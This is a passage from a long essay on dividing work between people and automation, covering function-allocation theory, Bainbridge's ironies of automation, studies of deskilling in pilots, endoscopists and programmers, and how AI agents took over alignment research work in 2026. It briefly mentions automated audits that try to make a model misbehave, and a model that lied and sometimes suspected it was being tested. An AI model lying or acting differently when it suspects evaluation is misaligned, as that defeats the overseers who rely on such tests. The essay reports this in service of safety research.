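Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject the idea that a machine can take a person's place in a task while everything else stays the same. "MABA-MABA" is a nickname for lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argue that working out who does what cannot succeed, because the important effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. In a passage quoted by de Winter and Dodou, Dekker adds that exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often in unanticipated ways, rather than replacing a human weakness.

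Suppose the shop company finds that its researcher judges results correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an agent 80 per cent. The agent is better at reading transcripts, so if the company assigns each task to whoever does it better, the agent takes over the reading and the researcher keeps the judging. But the researcher scored 90 per cent after reading the transcripts, and may no longer be that accurate without reading them. The company would have to measure the researcher again under the new arrangement to find out.

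De Winter and Dodou defend the list in two ways. They say it never implied simple substitution, because distinctively human abilities are so central to it. This misses the objection, since a person can have distinctive abilities and still exercise them less well when the surrounding work changes. Their stronger reply, which they take from Gavan Lintern, is that engineers have to decide which tasks to build a machine for, and a specialist who refuses to discuss the matter will have no influence on the decision. Dekker and Woods show that a company should not trust a comparison made before the work changes, but the company still has to divide the work.

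Dekker and Woods propose asking instead how people and automation can get along together. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) turns this question into two requirements for designers. People must be able to see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily when they see a need to. These requirements help designers decide how to build the agent but give almost no guidance on which tasks to assign it. In the shop study, the agent would display its markings as it made them, along with the conversations it planned to read next, and the researcher could correct its definition of a lie after the first twenty.

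### A theory of what gets automated

In 1993, Robert Fuld drew on his own design experience to criticise allocation as a practical process. Hancock and Scallen recall that he called formal function allocation problematic and frustrating to use while textbooks were still recommending it. Almost nobody replied to Fuld, and Hancock and Scallen thought this might mean the field agreed with him. In 2000, Fuld described allocation as a useful theory but not a practical method.

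Other specialists had reached similar conclusions about the methods. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, report that between 1988 and 1991 a NATO group reviewed the techniques its member countries used to analyse the human side of a design. The group judged function allocation the weakest class of technique. Most of the methods only ranked people against machines, so few could show how much a given division would improve or harm the whole system's performance. The group then held a workshop to find improvements, but nobody there presented a new technique. The participants did agree that designers have to allocate functions, and they recommended testing each division early, for example in a simulation. In 2014, Cummings still saw little progress.

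Specialists also disagreed about whether the choice could ever be rational. In a 1997 debate, summarised in *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998), Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that it could not, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued against them. Woods's side in the debate is compatible with the position he took as Dekker's co-author five years later, since someone can reject lists as a way to divide work and still think there are good and bad reasons for dividing it.

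De Winter and Dodou accept Fuld's description of the list and defend it on those terms, as a scientific theory meant to explain the allocations that designers have already made. They think it does well by standards such as simplicity and fit with the evidence. Machines have taken over routine, repetitive work, and people in highly automated systems mostly diagnose problems, plan and decide, much as the list predicts. Theories that emphasise how people and machines complement each other may offer insight, but they do not specify whether to automate a given task, and researchers cannot easily prove them wrong.

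This defence is weaker than it looks. The leftover principle also predicts that machines will take the routine work, so the pattern does not show that designers compare people with machines. The eleven statements are no longer a good guide to which tasks people will keep, because AI systems now do work from every part of the human column. That leaves only the rule that designers automate whatever machines do better. Even a good account of what designers usually do cannot show that they ought to do it. Yet De Winter and Dodou restate the rule to say that designers *must* automate such tasks, just after saying that the theory is not meant to guide engineering decisions.

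Their defence of the 1951 report is more persuasive. Besides the warnings about autopilots and about controllers taking over in an emergency, Fitts and his colleagues described how new equipment had stopped people learning. Assistants in air traffic centres had learned the controller's job by working beside the controller. After the centres introduced new boards for tracking flights, assistants in most of them could not see what the controller was doing. The group expected that the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools to replace that training. It counted training time and the upkeep of skills among the criteria for good equipment, but neither is in the list.

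In 1962, Fitts himself said he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading. De Winter and Dodou quote this verdict but defend the list anyway. Practitioners apparently agree with them, since a 1997 review found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

### What the critics would have designers do

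Under dynamic allocation, a task can pass between person and machine during the work. A designer has to choose what triggers the change, such as an estimate of how busy the person is, a fall in the person's accuracy, or the person's own decision. One research team estimated drivers' workload from their age, their speed and the curve of the road, and used the estimate to delay messages from the car's equipment. De Winter and Dodou doubt that such calculations would work outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver. Feigh and Pritchett add that each handover makes the work less predictable for the person.

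In the shop study, dynamic allocation could mean that the agent marks every conversation twice and passes those whose two marks conflict to a researcher. This uses the researcher's time well that day, but the researcher sees only odd cases, and none where the agent made the same mistake both times. A trigger that responds only to today's workload or errors will not give people practice they may need next year.

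Feigh and Pritchett do not offer a procedure for finding the best division. They set five requirements that any division should meet:

- Each person or machine must be capable of each task it receives.
- Each must also be capable of its whole set of tasks together, including at the busiest moments.
- The division must not demand an unreasonable amount of communication and coordination.
- It must suit the way the work unfolds over time, including unexpected events.
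- Designers must choose it deliberately and early, before they have built the technology.

The leftover principle can violate the second requirement even when it meets the first. Feigh and Pritchett want each person's tasks to form a coherent role, drawing on shared information and contributing to a goal the person can recognise. A researcher who chooses the question, renews the agent's computer access and decides on release has three tasks that share very little. Reading transcripts and then judging the result would be connected tasks, because the researcher would use the same conversations for both.

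Feigh and Pritchett also distinguish authority over a task from responsibility for its outcome. A company may let an agent design the test and mark the answers while a senior researcher remains responsible for the release. If the researcher cannot check the agent's work knowledgeably, they have to trust it without good reason, and others may then blame them for trusting it too much or too little. Companies normally consider both authority and responsibility when one person delegates to another. Feigh and Pritchett think that designers often hold machines to a lower standard, asking only whether they can carry out the task under expected conditions.

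Complementary allocation aims for person and machine to perform well together and for the person to remain able to contribute. The psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleagues in Zurich developed such a method, KOMPASS, for automated factories and described it in 2000. A design team assesses the work at three levels: the whole group of people and machines, each person's job, and the connection between a person and a machine. For each job, the team considers whether the person has a reasonably complete task, including planning and checking, and opportunities to learn. For each connection, it considers whether the person can understand what the machine is doing, how far the machine determines when and how they work, who has the authority to decide, and whether the person can change the division of tasks later.

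A team that applied these criteria to the shop study might let the agent write the code, run the test and mark most of the conversations. It might also have the researcher design part of the test and read a random sample of transcripts each week, including ones that were easy for the agent, even if the agent reads them more accurately. This would be a waste under comparison allocation, but complementary allocation can justify it if the reading improves the researcher's later judgment enough to be worth the time.

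KOMPASS therefore partly answers de Winter and Dodou's complaint that such theories do not specify what to automate. It gives a team reasons to leave some work with people, but no formula for weighing a clearer view of the process against ten hours of a researcher's time. The company would still have to find out which routine tasks help researchers judge well and how much of each they need to do.

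## How routine work supports difficult judgment

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", which describes how operators became monitors, also explains why people might need the routine part of a job to do the difficult part. An operator who takes over from an automatic system needs skill at the controls, knowledge of how the plant behaves, and an idea of what it is doing at that moment. Operators who run a plant by hand gain all three from their ordinary work, without anyone planning it.

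### Bainbridge's account of skill and knowledge

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, smoothly and with very few adjustments, because they know in advance how the plant will respond. A beginner has to wait to see how it responds, so they overshoot, correct too far, and make the process oscillate around the target. When a reading looks odd, the beginner may not be able to tell whether the plant has a fault or their last adjustment was wrong.

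Physical skills deteriorate when people do not use them. Bainbridge concluded that a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automatic plant may now be inexperienced. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than normal.

An unfamiliar fault also requires the operator to work out a new way of controlling the plant, which takes a lot of knowledge about how it behaves. People retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Bainbridge expected operators taught theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, to understand and remember little of it, because they would have no framework for it and would not connect it with the rest of the job.

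Finally, the operator needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge argued that operators remember the results of their own thinking, such as what they have predicted, what they have decided and what they plan to do next, rather than a list of readings. Suppose a tank is at 80 degrees. The person running it knows that it was at 70 a quarter of an hour ago, that they have since opened the cooling valve, and that the temperature should be falling by now. Someone who has just taken over sees only 80 degrees, which may look normal.

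Bainbridge therefore argued that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. But removing easy tasks can also free attention for the hard ones, as Limoncelli's team found. Which effect is stronger depends on how much skill, knowledge or awareness people were getting from the easy tasks.

The damage may also appear slowly. Many of the people monitoring automatic plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose operators stay for 40 years and a plant replaces the same number of them each year. Ten years after automation, a quarter of the operators have never run the plant by hand, and after 20 years, half have not. A company that tests its supervisors soon after automating may get a reassuring result that will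 not hold for their successors. Bainbridge's suggested remedies included simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift.

### Three different losses

Bainbridge describes three ways automation can leave a person unable to cope. Suppose a cooling pump fails and the automatic system hands control of the plant to whoever is on shift.

- **Fading.** An operator who ran the plant by hand for 15 years and has monitored it for ten once knew what to do, but is now slow and has forgotten some of it.
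- **Failure to learn.** An operator who joined after automation has read the procedure but has never controlled the plant through anything similar.
- **A missing picture.** An operator who ran the plant by hand last week has lost no skill, but has been busy with another unit all morning and does not know that the water level has been falling for an hour.

Only fading and failure to learn are deskilling. An expert's skill may fade within months, while a failure to learn affects the whole workforce only as experienced people leave. Fading is also easier to fix, because a rusty expert can refresh a skill that a newcomer has to learn from the beginning. A missing picture can affect even the best operator in the plant within an hour. Training will not prevent this, but the operator will recover if given time to catch up.

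Writers on deskilling often treat experts and newcomers together. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medicine, describes a group of accounts in which both trainees and practitioners lose opportunities for repetition, correction and consolidation. The cause may well be the same for both groups, but evidence that students learn less with AI does not show that experienced doctors forget what they know, or vice versa.

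People who stop doing a task usually get worse at it, which is a problem if they might have to take it over again, as plant operators and pilots do. If the machine will always do the task, the lost skill matters only if people also get worse at the work they still do. A test of whether routine work supports difficult judgment should therefore take away the routine work and measure the judgment. Most studies of deskilling have instead measured how well people perform the task that the machine took over.

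### When experience produces sound judgment

Routine work can support judgment only if people learn something from it that the judgment requires. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when this happens. Kahneman was known for showing that professionals' intuitions are often wrong, and Klein for studying experts whose intuitions are impressively right. They report that they expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

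Skilled intuition can be understood as recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of what they learned from earlier ones. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. They thought of a plausible option from past fires, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if it would not work. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who could not at first explain how they knew. Detailed interviews about particular cases revealed a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

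Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for this kind of intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs indicate what will happen, and people must be able to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fires and sick babies meet the first condition, but long-term political events do not. In a 15-year study, highly educated experts forecast such events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

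Misleading feedback can be worse than none. An early 20th-century doctor often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid, and confirmed it by feeling their tongues. The patients did develop typhoid, because he did not wash his hands between them. These results would have given him reason to feel sure of his judgment, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

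Routine tasks largely meet the two conditions by definition, but rare judgments often do not. An operator who adjusts a flow 20 times a shift and works 200 shifts a year makes 40,000 adjustments in ten years, most with a visible result. If a serious fault happens once a year, the same operator sees ten in that time. Any skill the operator has with serious faults must come largely from other sources, such as training, colleagues' stories or the 40,000 adjustments.

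The adjustments can teach the operator what normal looks like. Kahneman and Klein say that noticing when a situation is abnormal is one mark of real expertise. An operator who has seen thousands of ordinary start-ups may recognise that today's is different, even if they have never seen the fault causing it.

But skill at one task may not carry over to the next. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Practice at the easier task can even do harm if success makes people overconfident about the harder one. Finance professionals, for example, may feel sure of both their short-term and long-term judgments, even though they get plenty of feedback on the first and very little on the second.

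In some fields, people may have little skill to protect. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared people's judgments with those of simple formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and the rest showed no difference. The available signs were generally weak in these tasks, so using them consistently mattered more than experience. If years of practice have not made people better than a formula at a judgment, taking the practice away is unlikely to do much harm.

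### Whether experts' skills fade

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and then retested them. The pilots had kept most of their ability to read the instruments and move the controls, but had become significantly worse at the mental part of the work, including remembering procedures, visualising where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

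Airline pilots fly constantly, but automation handles much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, could fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator without it. The researchers varied the amount of automation and counted errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

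The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids switched off. But they missed 5 of 48 altitude assignments when they flew the arrival without the autopilot or the display that shows pilots which control movements to make, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of automation on performance during the arrival.

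The pilots did much worse at navigation. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it without the computer's route to refer to. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot has to break off a landing attempt, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the navigation errors the researchers counted.

The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of failed instruments, then made some instruments fail. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

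This is evidence of fading, and it fits the 1971 pattern. But Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, and they had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers. The false airspeed readings may be so confusing that most pilots would always have struggled with them. The navigation errors are stronger evidence, because using beacons was once an ordinary part of the job. Both tests measured how well pilots took back work that automation normally does, not whether their other decisions suffered.

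In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila described a 2018 case study that he and his colleagues conducted. A group of accountants had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article doesn't report how much worse they had become at these tasks, or whether they had also become worse at the accounting judgments that the system never made.

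The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of an endoscopist's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it.

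*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 done without its help in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

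The result bears on fading, but it is weaker than many news reports suggest. Endoscopists were not randomly assigned to use AI or go without, so anything else that changed over those months could explain the fall. For example, the number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The researchers had no data on how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the instrument, so they could not check whether they were hurrying.

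Even with the AI switched on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The AI may have made up for part of a real loss of skill, or patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Chance may also have contributed. The five women endoscopists began with a detection rate of 37.5 per cent and the 14 men with 25.2 per cent, and both groups ended at 22.4 per cent. A group whose rate is unusually high in one period will often be closer to average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss why the best-performing centres fell furthest.

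If the endoscopists did get worse, they may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and focused when working without it. An endoscopist who has relaxed could presumably concentrate again if the system were removed for good, whereas one who had lost the ability to spot adenomas would have to relearn it. The study cannot show which of these happened.

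Okumura, Kudo and colleagues found the opposite in a longer study in Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). They followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that had installed a detection system in half its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with the system to 2,356 without it, on similar patients. In the unassisted examinations, endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital installed the system got better, and the weaker ones stayed about the same.

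*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal that published the Japanese study, calls that study the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong for an observational study in one hospital, with developers of the system on the research team. Endoscopists may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. Still, the Japanese study is much longer than the Polish one and makes it doubtful that a fall of 6 points within months is typical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

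If the AI is always available, patients may gain even while their doctors' unaided skill declines. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. At hospitals that received a detection system, the share of examinations in which endoscopists found adenomas rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent, while the share at other hospitals fell slightly. The study did not test how the endoscopists performed without the system after they had started using it.

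### What newcomers fail to learn

These studies reveal little about beginners. The endoscopists in Poland were all highly experienced, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. An editorial that accompanied the American study warned that the device could become a crutch for trainees, hiding gaps in their skill until they have to work without it. The concern is that trainees may fail to learn the skill, and the evidence for this comes mostly from programmers and students.

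*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers. All of them knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for handling several operations at once. They completed short programming tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, said it was interested in how AI affects learning because people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI as it writes more of the code.

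Participants with the assistant scored an average of 50 per cent on the quiz, against 67 per cent for those without it, according to Scientific American. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with the assistant did worse than about three-quarters of those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Engineer's Codex. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The median was about 19.5 minutes with it and 23 without, a difference that could easily be chance in a group this small.

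Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40. But the participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning, or better programmers to begin with.

The trial is good evidence that people learn less when AI helps them with something new, though it covered only a single session and one piece of software. It also comes closer than the pilot or endoscopy studies to testing whether using AI for one task weakens a related skill. The assistant helped participants write code, and they then did worse at finding errors in code, which a person supervising an AI programmer has to do. But writing code with unfamiliar software was not routine for these engineers, so the trial does not show how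 much skill they would lose by handing over work they have already mastered.

Larger trials with students have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews them by how well each can establish cause and effect. In the most informative trial, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary AI chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam where nobody could use AI. Students with the hint version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam.

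Other trials have found both harm and benefit. In several trials with 1,222 participants in total, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions. In a trial by Barcaui, students who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, people who practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them improved by nearly one standard deviation.

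Fan suggests that the results depend on who does the thinking. Psychologists have found that practice which feels harder, because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes, often produces more lasting learning. A machine that removes the effort may also remove the learning. This is plausible, but the trials didn't test it directly, because they randomly assigned people to different kinds of help, not to different amounts of thinking. More effort also doesn't always help. In another trial Fan describes, students given only questions to reflect on often did nothing with them, while those given direct instructions were about three times as likely to revise their work.

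Fan concludes that nobody has yet shown AI to be eroding people's skills across whole populations, and that existing data could not show whether it is. The trials also measured learning over periods from an hour to a few months. Bainbridge worried about people who spend a whole career without the experience their predecessors learned from, and no trial has followed newcomers long enough to test that.

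### The missing picture

A person who can still do a job may have lost track of the particular case. Casner and colleagues found some evidence of this when they asked the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating, compared with 5 per cent when they navigated themselves. A pilot whose mind has wandered will know less about where the aircraft is if the computer suddenly fails.

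The pilots whose minds wandered most also made the most navigation errors when they flew without the computer. The correlation was 0.56, though with only 16 pilots the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the computer's work in their normal flying, and so lost the practice this would have given them. If so, pilots who don't keep track of what is happening on each flight lose their navigation skills over the years. But some people may just be worse at concentrating, with or without a computer.

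Keeping track of a flight is also a skill. Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without automation have to build a mental picture of the flight, rely on it and update it, and that the more worrying problems appeared in this work. The pilots in the navigation test could build that picture as they flew, because they were not taking over from a computer in an emergency. Their mistakes therefore suggest that they had become worse at building it, and are weaker evidence of what happens when a skilled pilot has no chance to do so.

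Bainbridge reported mixed results from earlier experiments. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. But when the aircraft itself had an emergency, pilots with an autopilot planned more, perhaps because they didn't also have to fly by hand. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had a single thing to control, and better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Giving up routine work can evidently help a person handle a difficult situation if that work would otherwise compete for their attention.

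The value of a current picture also depends on how much time a person has to act. When something fails within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge thought that even an up-to-date operator could not help and that only an automatic response would work. When there are hours to spare, a skilled person can study the case and catch up, so lacking a current picture delays them but need not cause a mistake. The lack is most dangerous when a person has a few minutes to act but would need half an hour to understand the situation.

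Better displays may help operators catch up faster, but Bainbridge doubted that they could fully replace involvement. People remember information better when they have had to think about what it means, so she speculated that operators may learn less about the plant from a display so clear that they take it in without thinking. The students who practised successfully with a chatbot and then did badly in the exam seem to have had a similar problem.

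### Telling useful routine work from drudgery

People who analyse data no longer do long multiplication by hand, and their judgment does not seem to have suffered. Much routine work is drudgery, and a task does not support judgment merely because it is routine. If it did, employers would have a reason to keep every tedious task that machines could do. Some arithmetic from the shop study shows how drudgery differs from routine work that supports judgment.

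To find the margin of error on the difference between the model's two rates of lying, 18 and 2 per cent of 200 conversations each, an analyst calculates

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/200 + 0.02 × 0.98/200) ≈ 0.057,

or about 6 percentage points either side of 16. Multiplying 0.18 by 0.82 on paper teaches the analyst nothing about the model, or about how far to trust the result. A calculator can do it, and nothing is lost.

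Knowing how the formula works is more useful. The number of conversations is under the square root, so the company would need four times as many to halve the margin. An analyst who knows this will be suspicious if a program reports a margin of 0.6 points from 400 conversations. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, information scientist Kevin Crowston says society should treat the ability to verify a calculation as a non-negotiable skill. People can keep that ability without doing every calculation themselves if they understand the method well enough to know roughly what the answer should be.

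The calculation treats the 400 conversations as independent. If many of them are near copies, the real margin is wider than 6 points, and someone who has written or read them is likely to notice. Reading 400 conversations may be more tedious than multiplying decimals, but it gives the analyst information that is missing from the formula and changes the judgment.

Routine work is worth leaving to people for the sake of their judgment if it teaches them something they use in judging, about either the kind of problem or the particular case, and if they can't learn it more efficiently another way. The tedium or difficulty of a task is a poor guide to whether it meets these conditions. People can learn about a particular case just by coming across facts that a summary would have left out, but learning about a kind of problem requires regular patterns and feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions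 imply.

An employer could test whether a routine task supports judgment by relieving some people of it at random and later comparing their judgments with those of people who still do it. Suppose people who still do the task are right 80 per cent of the time and the others 70 per cent. The employer would then need about 290 judgments from each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, and would have to know which judgments were correct. This is feasible for detecting adenomas, but not for a decision that comes up five times a year.

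The amount of routine work matters too. A newcomer may learn a great deal from the first 50 examples of a task and little from the next 500, while an expert may need only an occasional example to stay in practice. Aviation rules already allow for differences in how much practice people need. As Casner and colleagues explain, American pilots are allowed to fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but after only six months they are no longer allowed to fly on instruments, which relies more on mental skills that fade quickly.

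## What AI agents now do in alignment research and what people still do

Whether alignment researchers are losing routine work that supports their judgment depends on which tasks AI agents have already taken over. The division of work changed quickly during 2026, so a description from January may be out of date by December.

### Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026

In 2023 Jan Leike planned to automate alignment research at OpenAI. He later moved to Anthropic, and in January 2026 he wrote in the essay *Alignment is not solved* about how the work there had changed. At the start of 2025, researchers wrote most of their code by hand. A year later, Claude was writing almost all of it and could do standard jobs mostly by itself, such as collecting a model's answers, testing the model, or training it further on examples.

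Claude had also taken over work less mechanical than coding. It did most of the transcript reading, and it ran audits. In an audit, one AI model tries to make another misbehave in an invented situation, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and a separate model grades what happened. Leike called these audits very imperfect but the best measure of alignment his team had. The researcher in the shop study learned from reading transcripts that the model sometimes suspected a test, so Anthropic's agents were already doing a task that may support later judgments.

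People still supplied "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike wrote that such decisions took only a very small fraction of his team's research time. He thought they might be hard to automate because nobody knows how to evaluate them reliably. But he suggested that models could manage without good taste by trying many ideas, including ones an experienced researcher would reject, then discarding the poor results and repeating the most interesting experiments.

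In an informal poll around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a manager would give up at most a quarter of the team, the remaining three-quarters with the tools must be about as productive as the whole team without them, so the tools raise each person's output by about a third. That gain is modest for tools that wrote almost all the code. Perhaps writing code was not what held the research back, or perhaps managers wanted to keep people for work the tools could not do.

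As agents take over other work, people will also spend a larger share of their time on matters of taste, as they did on hard judgments in the hypothetical forty-hour week.

### What the companies reported later in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction 76 per cent of the time, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. People still had to supply the goal but no longer needed to supply the method. Anthropic described the human role as narrowing at every step and said people were still better, "for now", at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust, and recognising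 dead ends.

Anthropic also looked for signs that this advantage was shrinking. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed several models the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude that knew how the session had ended then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 per cent.

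Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong and left out those when the researcher chose well and Claude might not have, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude had better judgment than the researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because every model faced the same moments. With 129 cases, chance alone could put the 64 per cent figure anywhere from about 56 to 72 per cent. Still, the test suggests that models were improving at small research decisions, which Leike had treated as a possible obstacle.

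In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

By then, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person in its research organisation worked. This figure counts the time agents spend running, not what they discover, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. A night spent on a useless experiment adds as much to it as a night spent on a good one, so the figure doesn't mean that research was going three times as fast.

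OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from 18 November, described how uneven the agents' abilities were. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An agent that can sometimes complete several days' work may therefore still fail at a task that takes a person a couple of hours. Automation may also leave people with more than judgment, since in November OpenAI's agents still could not do some of the engineering reliably.

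There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, and it is second-hand. In March 2026, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) reported a view that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would probably catch up with Anthropic in automating their research, which implies that they were behind at the time. It also reported that Google DeepMind's work on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth, was going slowly even though strong teams had access to automation. The researchers kept meeting obstacles that were hard to anticipate, such as AI jurors whose opinions were too alike.

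Africa expected agents to do nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. He expected people to keep two other kinds of work for at least 18 months. One was turning a vague worry into a precise question, for example defining deception well enough to write a test that measures it. The other was deciding which research directions matter. He admitted he had little quantitative evidence about the first, and he described the second as his team's core function.

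### The April 2026 experiment

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project, including coming up with the ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises the experiment. The agents had to find better ways for a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

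The score was the share of a performance gap that the training closed:

(strong model's result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result).

Suppose the teacher answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 65 per cent after learning from the teacher, it has closed a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25. A score of 0 means it is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

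Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then spent another five days proposing ideas, running experiments, analysing the results and sharing what they found. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 110 hours in total, so the agents had far more time to search, though they cost only about $22 an hour.

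The agents' best method worked less well outside the conversational tasks on which it scored 0.97. It scored 0.94 on mathematics, which the agents had not worked on, but only 0.47 on programming, still about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems it uses to train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one method this way and used simple scoring, so a better trial might have found a gain.

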